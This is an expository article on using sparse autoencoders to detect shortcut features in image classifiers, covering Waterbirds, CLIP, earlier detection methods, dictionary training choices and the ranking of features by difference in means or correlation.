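# Finding shortcuts in image classifiers with sparse autoencoders

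## Shortcuts in image classifiers and what a sparse autoencoder adds

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples, but a label does not specify which part of the picture it refers to. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of which is hummingbirds. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched public photo collections and found pictures of feeders with no hummingbird that four different ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these pictures showed bees on the feeder, and the output was still "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees. The usual test score does not reveal the problem because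 the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

A *cue* is a visible property of an image, such as a feeder, a water background or a written word. A cue is a *shortcut* when it predicts the label in the training data but people want the classifier to rely on something else. For example, patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest drain. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues found in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) that classifiers for the condition do better on X-rays that show the drain. Many papers call relying on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the questioner's facial expressions.

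We cannot tell from statistics alone whether a cue is a shortcut. Grass behind a cow and horns on a cow both predict "cow", so someone has to decide which of them the classifier should use. Neuhaus and colleagues also distinguish harmless context from harmful shortcuts. People use context too, and a feeder that only raises the classifier's confidence in a visible hummingbird may do no harm. It becomes harmful when the feeder alone is enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird".

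### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To test a method for finding shortcuts, researchers need a dataset whose shortcut they already know. The usual choice is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut the birds out of photographs from CUB, a collection labelled by species. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) became "waterbirds", and all other species became "landbirds". They then pasted the birds onto water scenes (ocean or lake) and land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from a second collection, Places. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

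Two classes and two backgrounds make four *groups*, a group being one combination of true class and shortcut. The training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. A classifier can fail on a group that small at almost no cost to its average. Here is an invented example with 1,000 birds in the same 95-to-5 mix:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
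| Landbirds on land | 760 | 752 | 98.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 30 | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 190 | 186 | 97.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 4 | 40.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 972 | 97.2% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 97.2%. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%. A classifier that used only the background would get 950 of these images right, for an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

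Sagawa and colleagues got similar numbers on Waterbirds when they trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The network made no errors in any group on the training images, so it had in effect memorised the rare birds individually. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the training settings. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Anyone who reports a gain on Waterbirds should therefore say exactly which baseline they used.

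Someone who knows the groups can train against the shortcut directly. Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss on the worst-performing group, and with early stopping this brought worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. But the method needs a background label for every training image, and nobody labels backgrounds unless they already suspect that the classifier relies on them. Sparse autoencoders are of interest because they might reveal shortcuts that nobody has suspected yet.

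### Backbones, CLIP and linear classifiers

Most classifiers in this line of work start from a *backbone*, a network already trained on a large image collection. The backbone is often a vision transformer, which cuts the image into non-overlapping squares and turns each square into a vector called a *patch token*. One extra vector, the *CLS token*, serves at the end as the summary of the whole image. All the tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the tokens exchange information, then a small network processes each token separately, and the layer adds the results to the vectors it received. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. A ResNet has no such tokens, and its last stage gives one vector for the whole image, which has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50.

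CLIP, a model from OpenAI, combines an image encoder with a text encoder. Its training data are images with captions, and training pushes the vector (the *embedding*) of each image towards the embedding of its own caption. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This makes *zero-shot classification* possible, with no training on the task. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. The classifier puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a tabby cat", embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence is closest to the image. Because images and words share one embedding space, writing the word "tiger" across a photograph of something else can change the answer to "tiger".

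The other common arrangement is a linear classifier on frozen embeddings. Training leaves the backbone unchanged and fits only one weight per class for each number in the embedding. The score of a class is the weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Fitting the classifier takes little computation, and the question of what it uses is fairly simple because everything it uses is already in the embedding.

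### Shortcuts from pretraining and shortcuts from the task

Waterbirds is mainly a case of a shortcut that comes from the task's labels. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, fitted a linear classifier to frozen ResNet-50 embeddings of the Waterbirds training set and measured 60.2% on the worst group. They then fitted the same kind of classifier to a similar number of images with balanced backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose to 82.9%, give or take about four points. The backbone was identical in both runs, so most of the failure came from the skewed labels. The embedding contained the bird and the background, and the skewed data rewarded weight on the background. (Their average with the skewed data is only 83.1%, far below the 97.3% of Sagawa and colleagues. Much of that difference is probably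 bookkeeping. The test set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, and likewise for landbirds, and Sagawa and colleagues reweight the groups to the training mix before they average.)

Zero-shot classification uses no task labels, so any shortcut in it comes from pretraining. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts by breaking down the similarity of two embeddings into contributions from pairs of image regions. For two photographs of garbage trucks, much of CLIP's similarity came from a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are pretrained differently, responded to the truck itself. A linear classifier on CLIP embeddings scored 85.0% on eight truck classes, but 80.5% after the researchers added a logo to every image. Text in an image helps CLIP match it to a caption, which is presumably why text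 affects the embedding so strongly.

In a more worrying case from the same study, the researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, using two merged X-ray collections. It reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but in the more varied collection it labeled 40% of the scans from patients without COVID-19 as positive. The embeddings of positive scans resembled each other partly because of text-like annotations on the images. The two origins are hard to separate here, since pretraining made the text prominent and the merged data may have made it useful.

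Whether clean task data removes an inherited shortcut depends on how much of the network the second round of training can change. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, pretrained a network on them, and adapted it to new tasks. With a frozen backbone, the square still caused errors on the new task, even when squares were spread evenly over all the new classes. When every layer could change, the balanced data removed the effect. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also finds that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data correct them. Zero-shot CLIP and linear classifiers on frozen embeddings, both common settings for sparse autoencoders, do not get the full benefit of this correction.

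Some inherited shortcuts, such as JPEG traces, are also invisible, so no one will find them by looking at images, with or without a sparse autoencoder. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, and trained networks on the result. As they strengthened the link between class and setting, the networks did worse on the original test photographs and better on test photographs with the same link built in. Weaker links of this kind exist in ordinary data. In a large web collection, for example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

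### How people looked for shortcuts before

The heatmap, which colours each pixel by its contribution to a prediction, is the oldest of the tools still in wide use. Its best-known success is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). They examined a classifier that recognised horses well on a popular benchmark. Its heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so they also clustered them. In a different network, the clusters exposed a shortcut that they had missed when going through the heatmaps by hand. That network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image border, which was mostly plain blue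 for aeroplanes.

In both cases somebody had to notice something odd. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how often people do. They trained networks that verifiably relied on a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, and asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had not been told about a shortcut gave the faulty model a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw an explanation, which was still not a rejection. Among participants who knew what to look for, only TCAV led to rejection, with a median of 2. TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user has defined in advance. Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not depend on it. A reply, *Explainer Divergence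 Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a different way to score explanations and rated some of them more favorably.

A heatmap also shows only where the evidence lies, so it cannot reveal cues that have no location, as Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (10 or 32, depending on the dataset) and redraws the image from them. They ranked the numbers by how well each one separates the classes, then varied a high-ranking one to see how the redrawn image changed. A person had to review only the top three. The method found the background shortcut in Waterbirds. It also found a previously unreported shortcut in a set of lemon photographs, where the bad lemons were shown in close-up. But the autoencoder learns from the images, not from the classifier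 under study, so it can show that a shortcut is available but not whether a given classifier uses it.

Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder with class-wise neural PCA, a method closer to sparse autoencoders. For one class, they multiply each number in the last vector before the output by the class's weight for it, so the products sum to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis over the class's training images then finds the directions along which these products vary most, and each direction contributes a definite amount to the score. For each of the top 128 directions per class, they adjust a plain grey image to increase that direction, and they keep the ten directions whose images yield the most confident predictions. A person looks at these ten images next to the training images that score highest on the same directions. This takes about 45 seconds per class,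 and took about 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the list, 322 shortcuts in 233 classes remained. For 100 of these shortcuts, the group collected 75 photographs each that show the shortcut without the object, and published them as Spurious ImageNet.

That is a good result for two days' work, but the method has limits. The grey-image step needs a backbone trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because an ordinary one produces meaningless noise. The method also requires the directions it finds to be orthogonal, and the network's own directions may not be. The analysis covers one class at a time and only the final layer.

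### From neurons to a dictionary of features

One could also inspect the backbone's neurons directly, where a neuron is a single number in the activation, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Neuhaus and colleagues expect this in their setting because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its last layer for 1,000 classes, and because earlier work that judged neurons individually had counted the same neuron as the real object for one class and as a shortcut for another.

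Darbinyan and colleagues tried to remove background information from Waterbirds embeddings neuron by neuron. They scored each neuron by how much it depends on bird pixels rather than background pixels, and kept the highest-scoring ones. In ResNet-50, keeping the top 100 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, keeping the top neurons made the results worse, most likely because hardly any neuron responded only to the bird or only to the background. Learning a new set of directions, each a weighted mix of many neurons, worked much better. In ResNet-50, this raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7%, close to the 82.9% from balanced data. This suggests that bird and background information can be separated using combinations of neurons, but not single neurons. However, they needed the background label of every training image to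 find these directions.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for useful directions without any labels. It is a small network that takes an activation $x$ from one layer of the backbone and rewrites it as

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,n_j+b+\varepsilon(x).$$

Each $n_j$ is a direction of length one. The $m$ directions form the dictionary, and $m is usually many times the number of neurons. The number $f_j(x)$ measures how strongly direction $j$ is present in this activation. A direction together with its activation $f_j$ is a *feature*. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. For an image of a gull over the sea, the sum might have large terms for open water and white plumage and some smaller terms, with all other features at zero.

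Writing $\hat{x}$ for the sum without the error, the basic form of training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\lvert f_j(x)\rvert.$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activation. The second penalises every active feature, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could easily produce an accurate copy by using a little of every feature. The penalty forces the SAE to describe each activation with few features. The hope is that each feature, having to account for more of the activation, will represent one recognisable thing, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A person finds out what a feature represents by looking at the images on which $f_j$ is highest.

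Joseph and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons in CLIP by turning each one up and recording which words in a 5,000-word vocabulary became much more probable for the image. Steering a quarter of the neurons in one layer made about 50 words much more probable, while steering a quarter of the SAE features did so for about 550. The share of units that responded well to steering was similar, at 10–15%, so much of the advantage comes from the number of features. Having more features still helps with finding shortcuts, because inspecting units won't reveal a cue that has no readable unit of its own.

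A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels for the background or the scanner, and nobody has to name a cue before the search begins, as they do with TCAV. Someone can find a shortcut just by scrolling through the features and noticing one whose top images all show feeders. Unlike the latent variables in a variational autoencoder, the features come from the activations that the classifier itself uses, so a person can set a suspicious feature to zero and see whether the prediction changes. SHIFT, a method for language models that inspired much of the work on images, relies on setting features to zero in this way.

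The drawback of an SAE is that it offers thousands of candidates, most of them harmless, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues showed a person ten per class. Some recent work tries to do without the person. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside a vision transformer feed into one another, and automatically flags concepts the network relies on for a class even though they rarely occur with it in unbiased images. It reports shortcuts for "hummingbird" and "freight car", two classes where Neuhaus and colleagues had found them by eye. But someone still has to supply the unbiased images, and choosing them takes some idea of what the bias might be.

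## Training the autoencoder: backbone, layer, tokens and images

Looking through the autoencoder's features can reveal a shortcut only if the dictionary has a feature for it. Whether it does depends on the backbone and layer that supply the activations, the tokens used, the dictionary size, the sparsity rule and the training images.

### Backbone and layer

The classifier under study usually determines the backbone, since the SAE has to work on the activations that the classifier reads. But backbones differ in what they represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP and on DINOv2 and looked for the same features in both. One CLIP feature responds to the Rio skyline, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2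 feature also responds to the Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet images show lamps. If the photographs of one class came mostly from one country, this might show up as a single feature in an SAE trained on CLIP but not in one trained on DINOv2.

For a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, the obvious place for the SAE is the embedding, since that is the classifier's only input. Earlier layers may represent a cue more cleanly, before the network has combined it with other information, and Joseph and colleagues suspect this is true of diffuse cues such as backgrounds. However, later layers can discard or change what an early feature represents.

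Changing the patch tokens in CLIP's last layer cannot change the prediction, because only the CLS token goes on to the output. Studying how patches affect the prediction therefore requires an earlier layer.

### CLS token or patch tokens

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, which turns an image into about 50 tokens. Each activation has 768 numbers, and each SAE has 64 times as many features (49,152). Typically 300 to 700 of these features were active on a patch token, compared with an average of 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for GPT-2, a small language model. Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than patches at the edge, presumably because the subject is usually there. Having so many active features makes shortcuts harder to find, because a person inspecting a single patch has several hundred features to look through.

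Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) offer four possible reasons why images activate so many more features than text in *Prisma*, a software toolkit with more than 80 trained SAEs. First, images may hold more information than text. Second, CLIP has far fewer tokens in which to represent that information. With 500 features on each of 50 tokens, an image has 25,000 activations, about as many as 25 features on each of the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can read at once. Third, the CLS token has to summarise the whole image and may need more features than a patch. Fourth, the training recipes come from language models and may not suit images. The question is still open, and the count also depends on the sparsity penalty. Most of the Prisma SAEs for all tokens have between 1,100 and 2,100 active features and explain about 98% of the variance in the activations. In one layer, a stronger penalty reduced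 the number of active features to 718 and the explained variance to 91%.

The CLS token changes a great deal from layer to layer. At first it has collected little from the patches, and an SAE trained on it alone uses only a small part of its dictionary. These are the Prisma measurements for such SAEs, with an L1 penalty and with a top-k rule that keeps the 64 most active features:

| Layer (of 12) | L1: variance explained | L1: features in use | Top-k: variance explained | Top-k: features in use |
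|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 5.5% |
| 7th | 92% | 29% | 92% | 29% |
| 9th | 76% | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| 12th | 65% | 100% | 84% | 98% |

Reconstruction is worst in the last layer, where a classifier reads the token. The L1 dictionary leaves about a third of the variance there unexplained.

An SAE trained on patch tokens can also show where in an image a feature is active. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) built PatchSAE to do this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. They trained it on ImageNet, using the CLS token and all 196 patch tokens from the 11th of 12 layers in a finer-grained CLIP. To locate a feature, they multiply each image patch by the feature's activation there, so the picture stays bright where the feature is active and goes dark elsewhere. One feature covered the hen in two very different pictures, while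 features for "yellow" and "net" were active in only one of them. Another feature responds to the printed word "milk".

If the top images of a feature all show gulls over the sea, the feature may represent the gull, the sea or both. A map of the active patches often shows which, but it isn't proof. By the 11th layer the patches have exchanged information many times, so a patch of sky beside the gull may contain information about the gull.

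Small cues can score low, depending on how patch values are combined into a score for the whole image. PatchSAE counts the patches in which the feature is active, so water that fills half the picture scores high and a hospital tag that fills one patch scores low. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) take the highest value over all patches when they need one number per image, so the tag can score as high as the water.

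### Dictionary size and sparsity rule

A larger dictionary has room for rarer cues, but it can also split one cue into several narrower features, such as calm water, waves and harbours. It can also cause absorption, where a general water feature stops responding to harbours because the harbour feature already accounts for them. Removing the water feature then leaves the harbour feature in place. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features from CLIP and DINOv2 with human-annotated concepts, and checked the matches by altering the annotated attributes. They found that a larger dictionary can match the alterations less well.

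With an L1 penalty, the number of active features can vary from one activation to the next. But the penalty also causes shrinkage, as *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes. Because the penalty grows with a feature's strength, the SAE systematically underestimates how strong each active feature is. If the water feature comes out at 80% of its true strength, the other 20% goes into the reconstruction error and remains there when the feature is set to zero.

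A top-k SAE computes a score for every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other features' scores, an effect that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls rank interference. With k = 64, a feature that ranks 65th is set to zero. The feature for a faint watermark could therefore be active in a plain image but zero in a busy one, where more features outrank it. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a busy image can use more than k features and a plain one fewer. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own. This should keep broad features such as water intact, because the smallest dictionary has no room for narrower ones such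 as harbours.

The choice of rule affects what the autoencoder learns as a single feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained with different rules on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The L1 version learned features that look like whole digits, while the versions using Top-k, BatchTopK and JumpReLU (which keeps only scores above a learned threshold) learned pen strokes. In bird photographs, one rule might similarly produce a "gull at sea" feature where another produces "sea", though nobody has shown this.

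We don't know which rule gives the most readable features for images. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model use captions of image patches to guess what a feature represents, then predict the feature's activation on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Over three backbones and three datasets, average scores were 0.15 to 0.35 for L1 SAEs, 0.02 to 0.16 for top-k SAEs, and 0.28 to 0.43 for matching pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly pick the best-fitting feature and subtract its contribution. But about half the features were active in the L1 SAEs, a fifth in the top-k SAEs, and under 1% in the matching pursuit SAEs, so we can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of density. Poor captions could also lower the scores.

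### Training images: rare cues and merged cues

Joseph and colleagues trained general SAEs on ImageNet and task-specific ones on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Waterbirds is small, so they added rotated, cropped, mirrored and higher-contrast copies. General images offer variety, and the features learned from them carry over to some extent. Lim and colleagues found that ImageNet features pick out the same thing in other datasets when it occurs there. But training on ImageNet doesn't reward a feature for a cue that ImageNet lacks, such as a chest drain.

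Rare cues have the same problem in a milder form. Training minimises an average, and a cue in one token out of 10,000 hardly affects it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which fail to reappear in a second SAE are mostly ones that rarely fire, and that each has little effect on average. But a cue with little average effect can still determine worst-group accuracy if it matters only for the 56 waterbirds on land.

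The task's own images do contain the cue, but they also contain its correlation with the label, which gives the SAE a reason to merge the cue with the object. Let $o$ be the direction for the object and $c$ the direction for the cue, both of length one and at right angles, and suppose an image contains both at strength 1. Two separate features reproduce $o+c$ exactly, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single merged feature does it too:

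$$o+c=\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{o+c}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad \text{penalty }\sqrt{2}\,\lambda\approx 1.41\,\lambda.$$

If the data are perfectly confounded, meaning that the shortcut always predicts the label, the merged feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty on every image of the class, and separating object and cue doesn't lower the SAE's loss. Training still favours merging when there are a few exceptions, because a large dictionary can hold $o$, $c$ and the merged direction, and use the merged one whenever object and cue occur together. Training a top-k SAE also favours merging, because a merged feature takes up one of the k places instead of two. A broad image collection weakens this effect, since gulls and sea each appear in many other combinations.

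Merging is also more likely when the backbone represents the cue and the object with similar directions. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in one pass, and Costa and colleagues show that this favours dictionaries whose directions are nearly at right angles.

### Cues spread over many features or left in the error

Even a common, unmerged cue may have no single feature. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, observed that DINOv2 features often have holes. The feature for grass, for example, covers some patches of a lawn, and other features cover the rest. They attribute this partly to the training loss, which treats every patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the loss, so training does not favor using one feature for a connected region. When searching for shortcuts, a dozen water features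 may therefore each look unimportant, and removing any one of them changes little.

Their remedy divides each patch's activations into a smooth part, which should resemble that of the neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings, and on DINOv2 it gave more coherent regions under all four sparsity rules they tried. However, it reconstructs fine variation from patch to patch less accurately. They consider that variation unimportant for concepts, but it includes any logo or tag that fills a single patch.

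A cue can also sit in the reconstruction error. When Stevens and colleagues change a feature, they add the original error back to the edited activation, so that the edit changes nothing else. Anything in the error therefore survives every edit. With a linear classifier one can measure how much it matters. If $w$ holds the weights for a class, the score (apart from the classifier's constant) is

$$\langle w,x\rangle=\sum_j f_j(x)\,\langle w,n_j\rangle+\langle w,b\rangle+\langle w,\varepsilon(x)\rangle.$$

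If the last term is clearly larger for images with the cue than for similar images without it, part of the shortcut lies outside the dictionary. The term is worth computing even when the error is small, because a classifier can put a large weight on a direction that contributes little variance.

### How much depends on the random seed

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of 131,000 features recurred across seeds in SAEs trained on a language model.

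The most direct evidence for images comes from *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026). Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in every other SAE, and removed the two features separately from the backbone's activations. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in output was at most half the size of the change from removing the sampled feature.

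| Backbone and layer (of 12) | Features | Active per token | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 6th | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP (a relative of CLIP), 11th | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, 11th | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so chance doesn't explain the matches. Doubling the dictionary at the 11th DINOv2 layer lowered the share from 70% to 41%. Li used only 4,000 training images, and more data might help. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability grows with training data, up to about 64% of features at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128. At k = 256, it stayed near zero regardless of the amount of data. Both results suggest that having many active features reduces stability, which is a concern for vision SAEs with hundreds of them per patch, though Li's settings also differ in layer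 and backbone.

One proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, builds each direction as a mixture of cluster centres from the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) showed that its reported stability came from giving every run the same starting dictionary. When runs started from random dictionaries, archetypal SAEs trained on a language model differed more between runs than ordinary top-k SAEs did.

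A feature that responds to water and changes the predictions when removed can reveal a real shortcut, even if it doesn't appear in SAEs trained from other seeds. But failing to find a shortcut in one dictionary is weak evidence that there is none, and training a second SAE from another seed gives another chance to find one.

Features can also look meaningful when the SAE has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares rarely firing features from four of the CLIP SAEs from Joseph and colleagues with those from SAEs of the same shape and random weights. In two layers, some trained features were clearer than the random ones. In the other two, many were ambiguous, and the difference was not always sharp. CLIP gives similar images similar activations, so even a random direction probably activates on some images that resemble each other. For language models, *Automated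 Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem, in which the network itself is untrained.

### Checks before trusting a dictionary

Reconstruction quality comes first. The usual measure is the explained variance,

$$1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. It should cover the token that the classifier reads, because an average over all tokens is mostly about patches. It also needs a baseline. When Li froze the directions at random and trained only the rest of the SAE, the result still explained 82% to 89% of the variance, against 90% to 96% for full training. So a figure of 85% alone is no evidence of meaningful features. Nor is a higher one: the SAEs that Chiaburu and colleagues tested explained 89% to 99%, and their features still scored poorly for readability.

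The next check is to count unused features, which never fire on any image. In the third layer of CLIP, the L1 SAE for the CLS token used only about 1,250 of its 49,152 features. That may be harmless in such an early layer, where the token holds little information about the image, but in a late layer it would mean that the dictionary is much smaller than it appears. In standard L1 SAEs for language models, Brzozowski and Chung found that about 20% of roughly 4,000 features were unused. Their fix constrains the directions that detect and reconstruct each feature to have an inner product of one. This brought the unused share close to zero and made the dictionaries more stable across seeds.

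A final check is to give the classifier the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, with no feature removed. Its accuracy should hardly change. Many papers instead report recovered loss, which is 100% if the reconstruction does as well as the original activation and 0% if it does no better than an activation of all zeros. Recovered loss can be misleading for CLIP. In the Prisma tables of Joseph and colleagues, the loss is 6.76 with the original activations and 6.91 with zeros, which is what uniform guessing among 1,000 classes would give. The difference is only 0.15, probably because the calculation omits the factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarities. In some layers the reconstruction even lowers the loss, perhaps because it filters out noise. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it should be broken down by group wherever group labels exist. If worst-group accuracy rises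 before any feature is removed, the SAE has probably left part of the shortcut in the reconstruction error, and searching the features won't reveal that part.

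## Ranking thousands of features and judging which are shortcuts

A dictionary that passes these checks still has too many features to inspect one by one. At ten seconds each, 49,152 features would take about 137 hours. Researchers therefore score the features and inspect only the top-ranked ones. Scores differ in the labels they require, and those labels determine whether researchers can use a score to find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

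### Scores for a shortcut with a name

The simplest score compares images that show the cue with images that don't. Joseph and colleagues split the training images into a set $D_A$ with the cue and a set $D_{\bar A}$ without it. They select every feature whose mean activation is higher on the first set by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{x\in D_A} f_j(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\bar A}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\bar A}} f_j(x)\;>\;\tau .$$

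This needs a cue label for every image in both sets. To choose $\tau$, they try values from 0.000001 to 1, set the selected features to zero, and measure accuracy by group on validation images, so those images need class labels as well. For written words, they could make the cue labels themselves by writing a word onto a copy of each photograph. The original and the copy differ only in the text, which makes the comparison about as clean as possible.

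The test is less reliable on ordinary training data, because a feature for the object can also pass it. In the invented set of 1,000 birds from the first section, suppose a feature has activation 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird, whatever the background. Of the 230 birds on water, 190 are waterbirds, so the feature's mean activation is 0.83. Of the 770 birds on land, 10 are waterbirds, so the mean is 0.01. The difference of about 0.81 could put this feature near the top of a list of supposed water features, even though it responds only to the type of bird. Computing the difference separately within each class, or using equally many images from each group, would reduce it to zero for this feature.

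Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use equal groups. They set $s_i=1$ if image $i$ shows the cue and $s_i=0$ if it doesn't, and rank the features by their Pearson correlation with $s$:

$$\rho_j=\frac{\sum_i \bigl(f_j(x_i)-\bar f_j\bigr)\bigl(s_i-\bar s\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(f_j(x_i)-\bar f_j\bigr)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(s_i-\bar s\bigr)^2}} .$$

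They need labels for only 25 to 200 images in each of the four groups. They also tried using just two groups from one class, such as benign skin lesions with and without a coloured bandage. This also avoids the bird-feature problem, because a feature that only tracks the class can't distinguish between two groups of the same class.

For a yes-or-no cue that appears in a share $p$ of the images, the correlation is the difference in means divided by the feature's standard deviation $\sigma_j$, times a constant:

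$$\rho_j=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{\bar f_j^{\,\text{with}}-\bar f_j^{\,\text{without}}}{\sigma_j}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma_j$ can change the ranking. Here are four invented features on 100 images with water and 100 without. Each feature has the same strength whenever it is active.

| Feature | Strength | Active, of 100 with water | Active, of 100 without | Difference in means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
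| Bright sky | 5.0 | 80 | 60 | 1.00 (1st) | 0.22 (3rd) |
| Open water | 0.8 | 90 | 5 | 0.68 (2nd) | 0.85 (1st) |
| Harbour | 6.0 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 (3rd) | 0.23 (2nd) |
| White plumage | 2.0 | 50 | 40 | 0.20 (4th) | 0.10 (4th) |

The difference in means gives higher scores to features with large activations, so the sky feature ranks first even though it is a poor sign of water. Removing the sky feature would also affect 60 of the 100 images without water. The correlation does not depend on a feature's scale, and it ranks the open water feature first. The harbour feature gets a low correlation because harbours are rare, although it may matter a great deal in the ten images where it is active.

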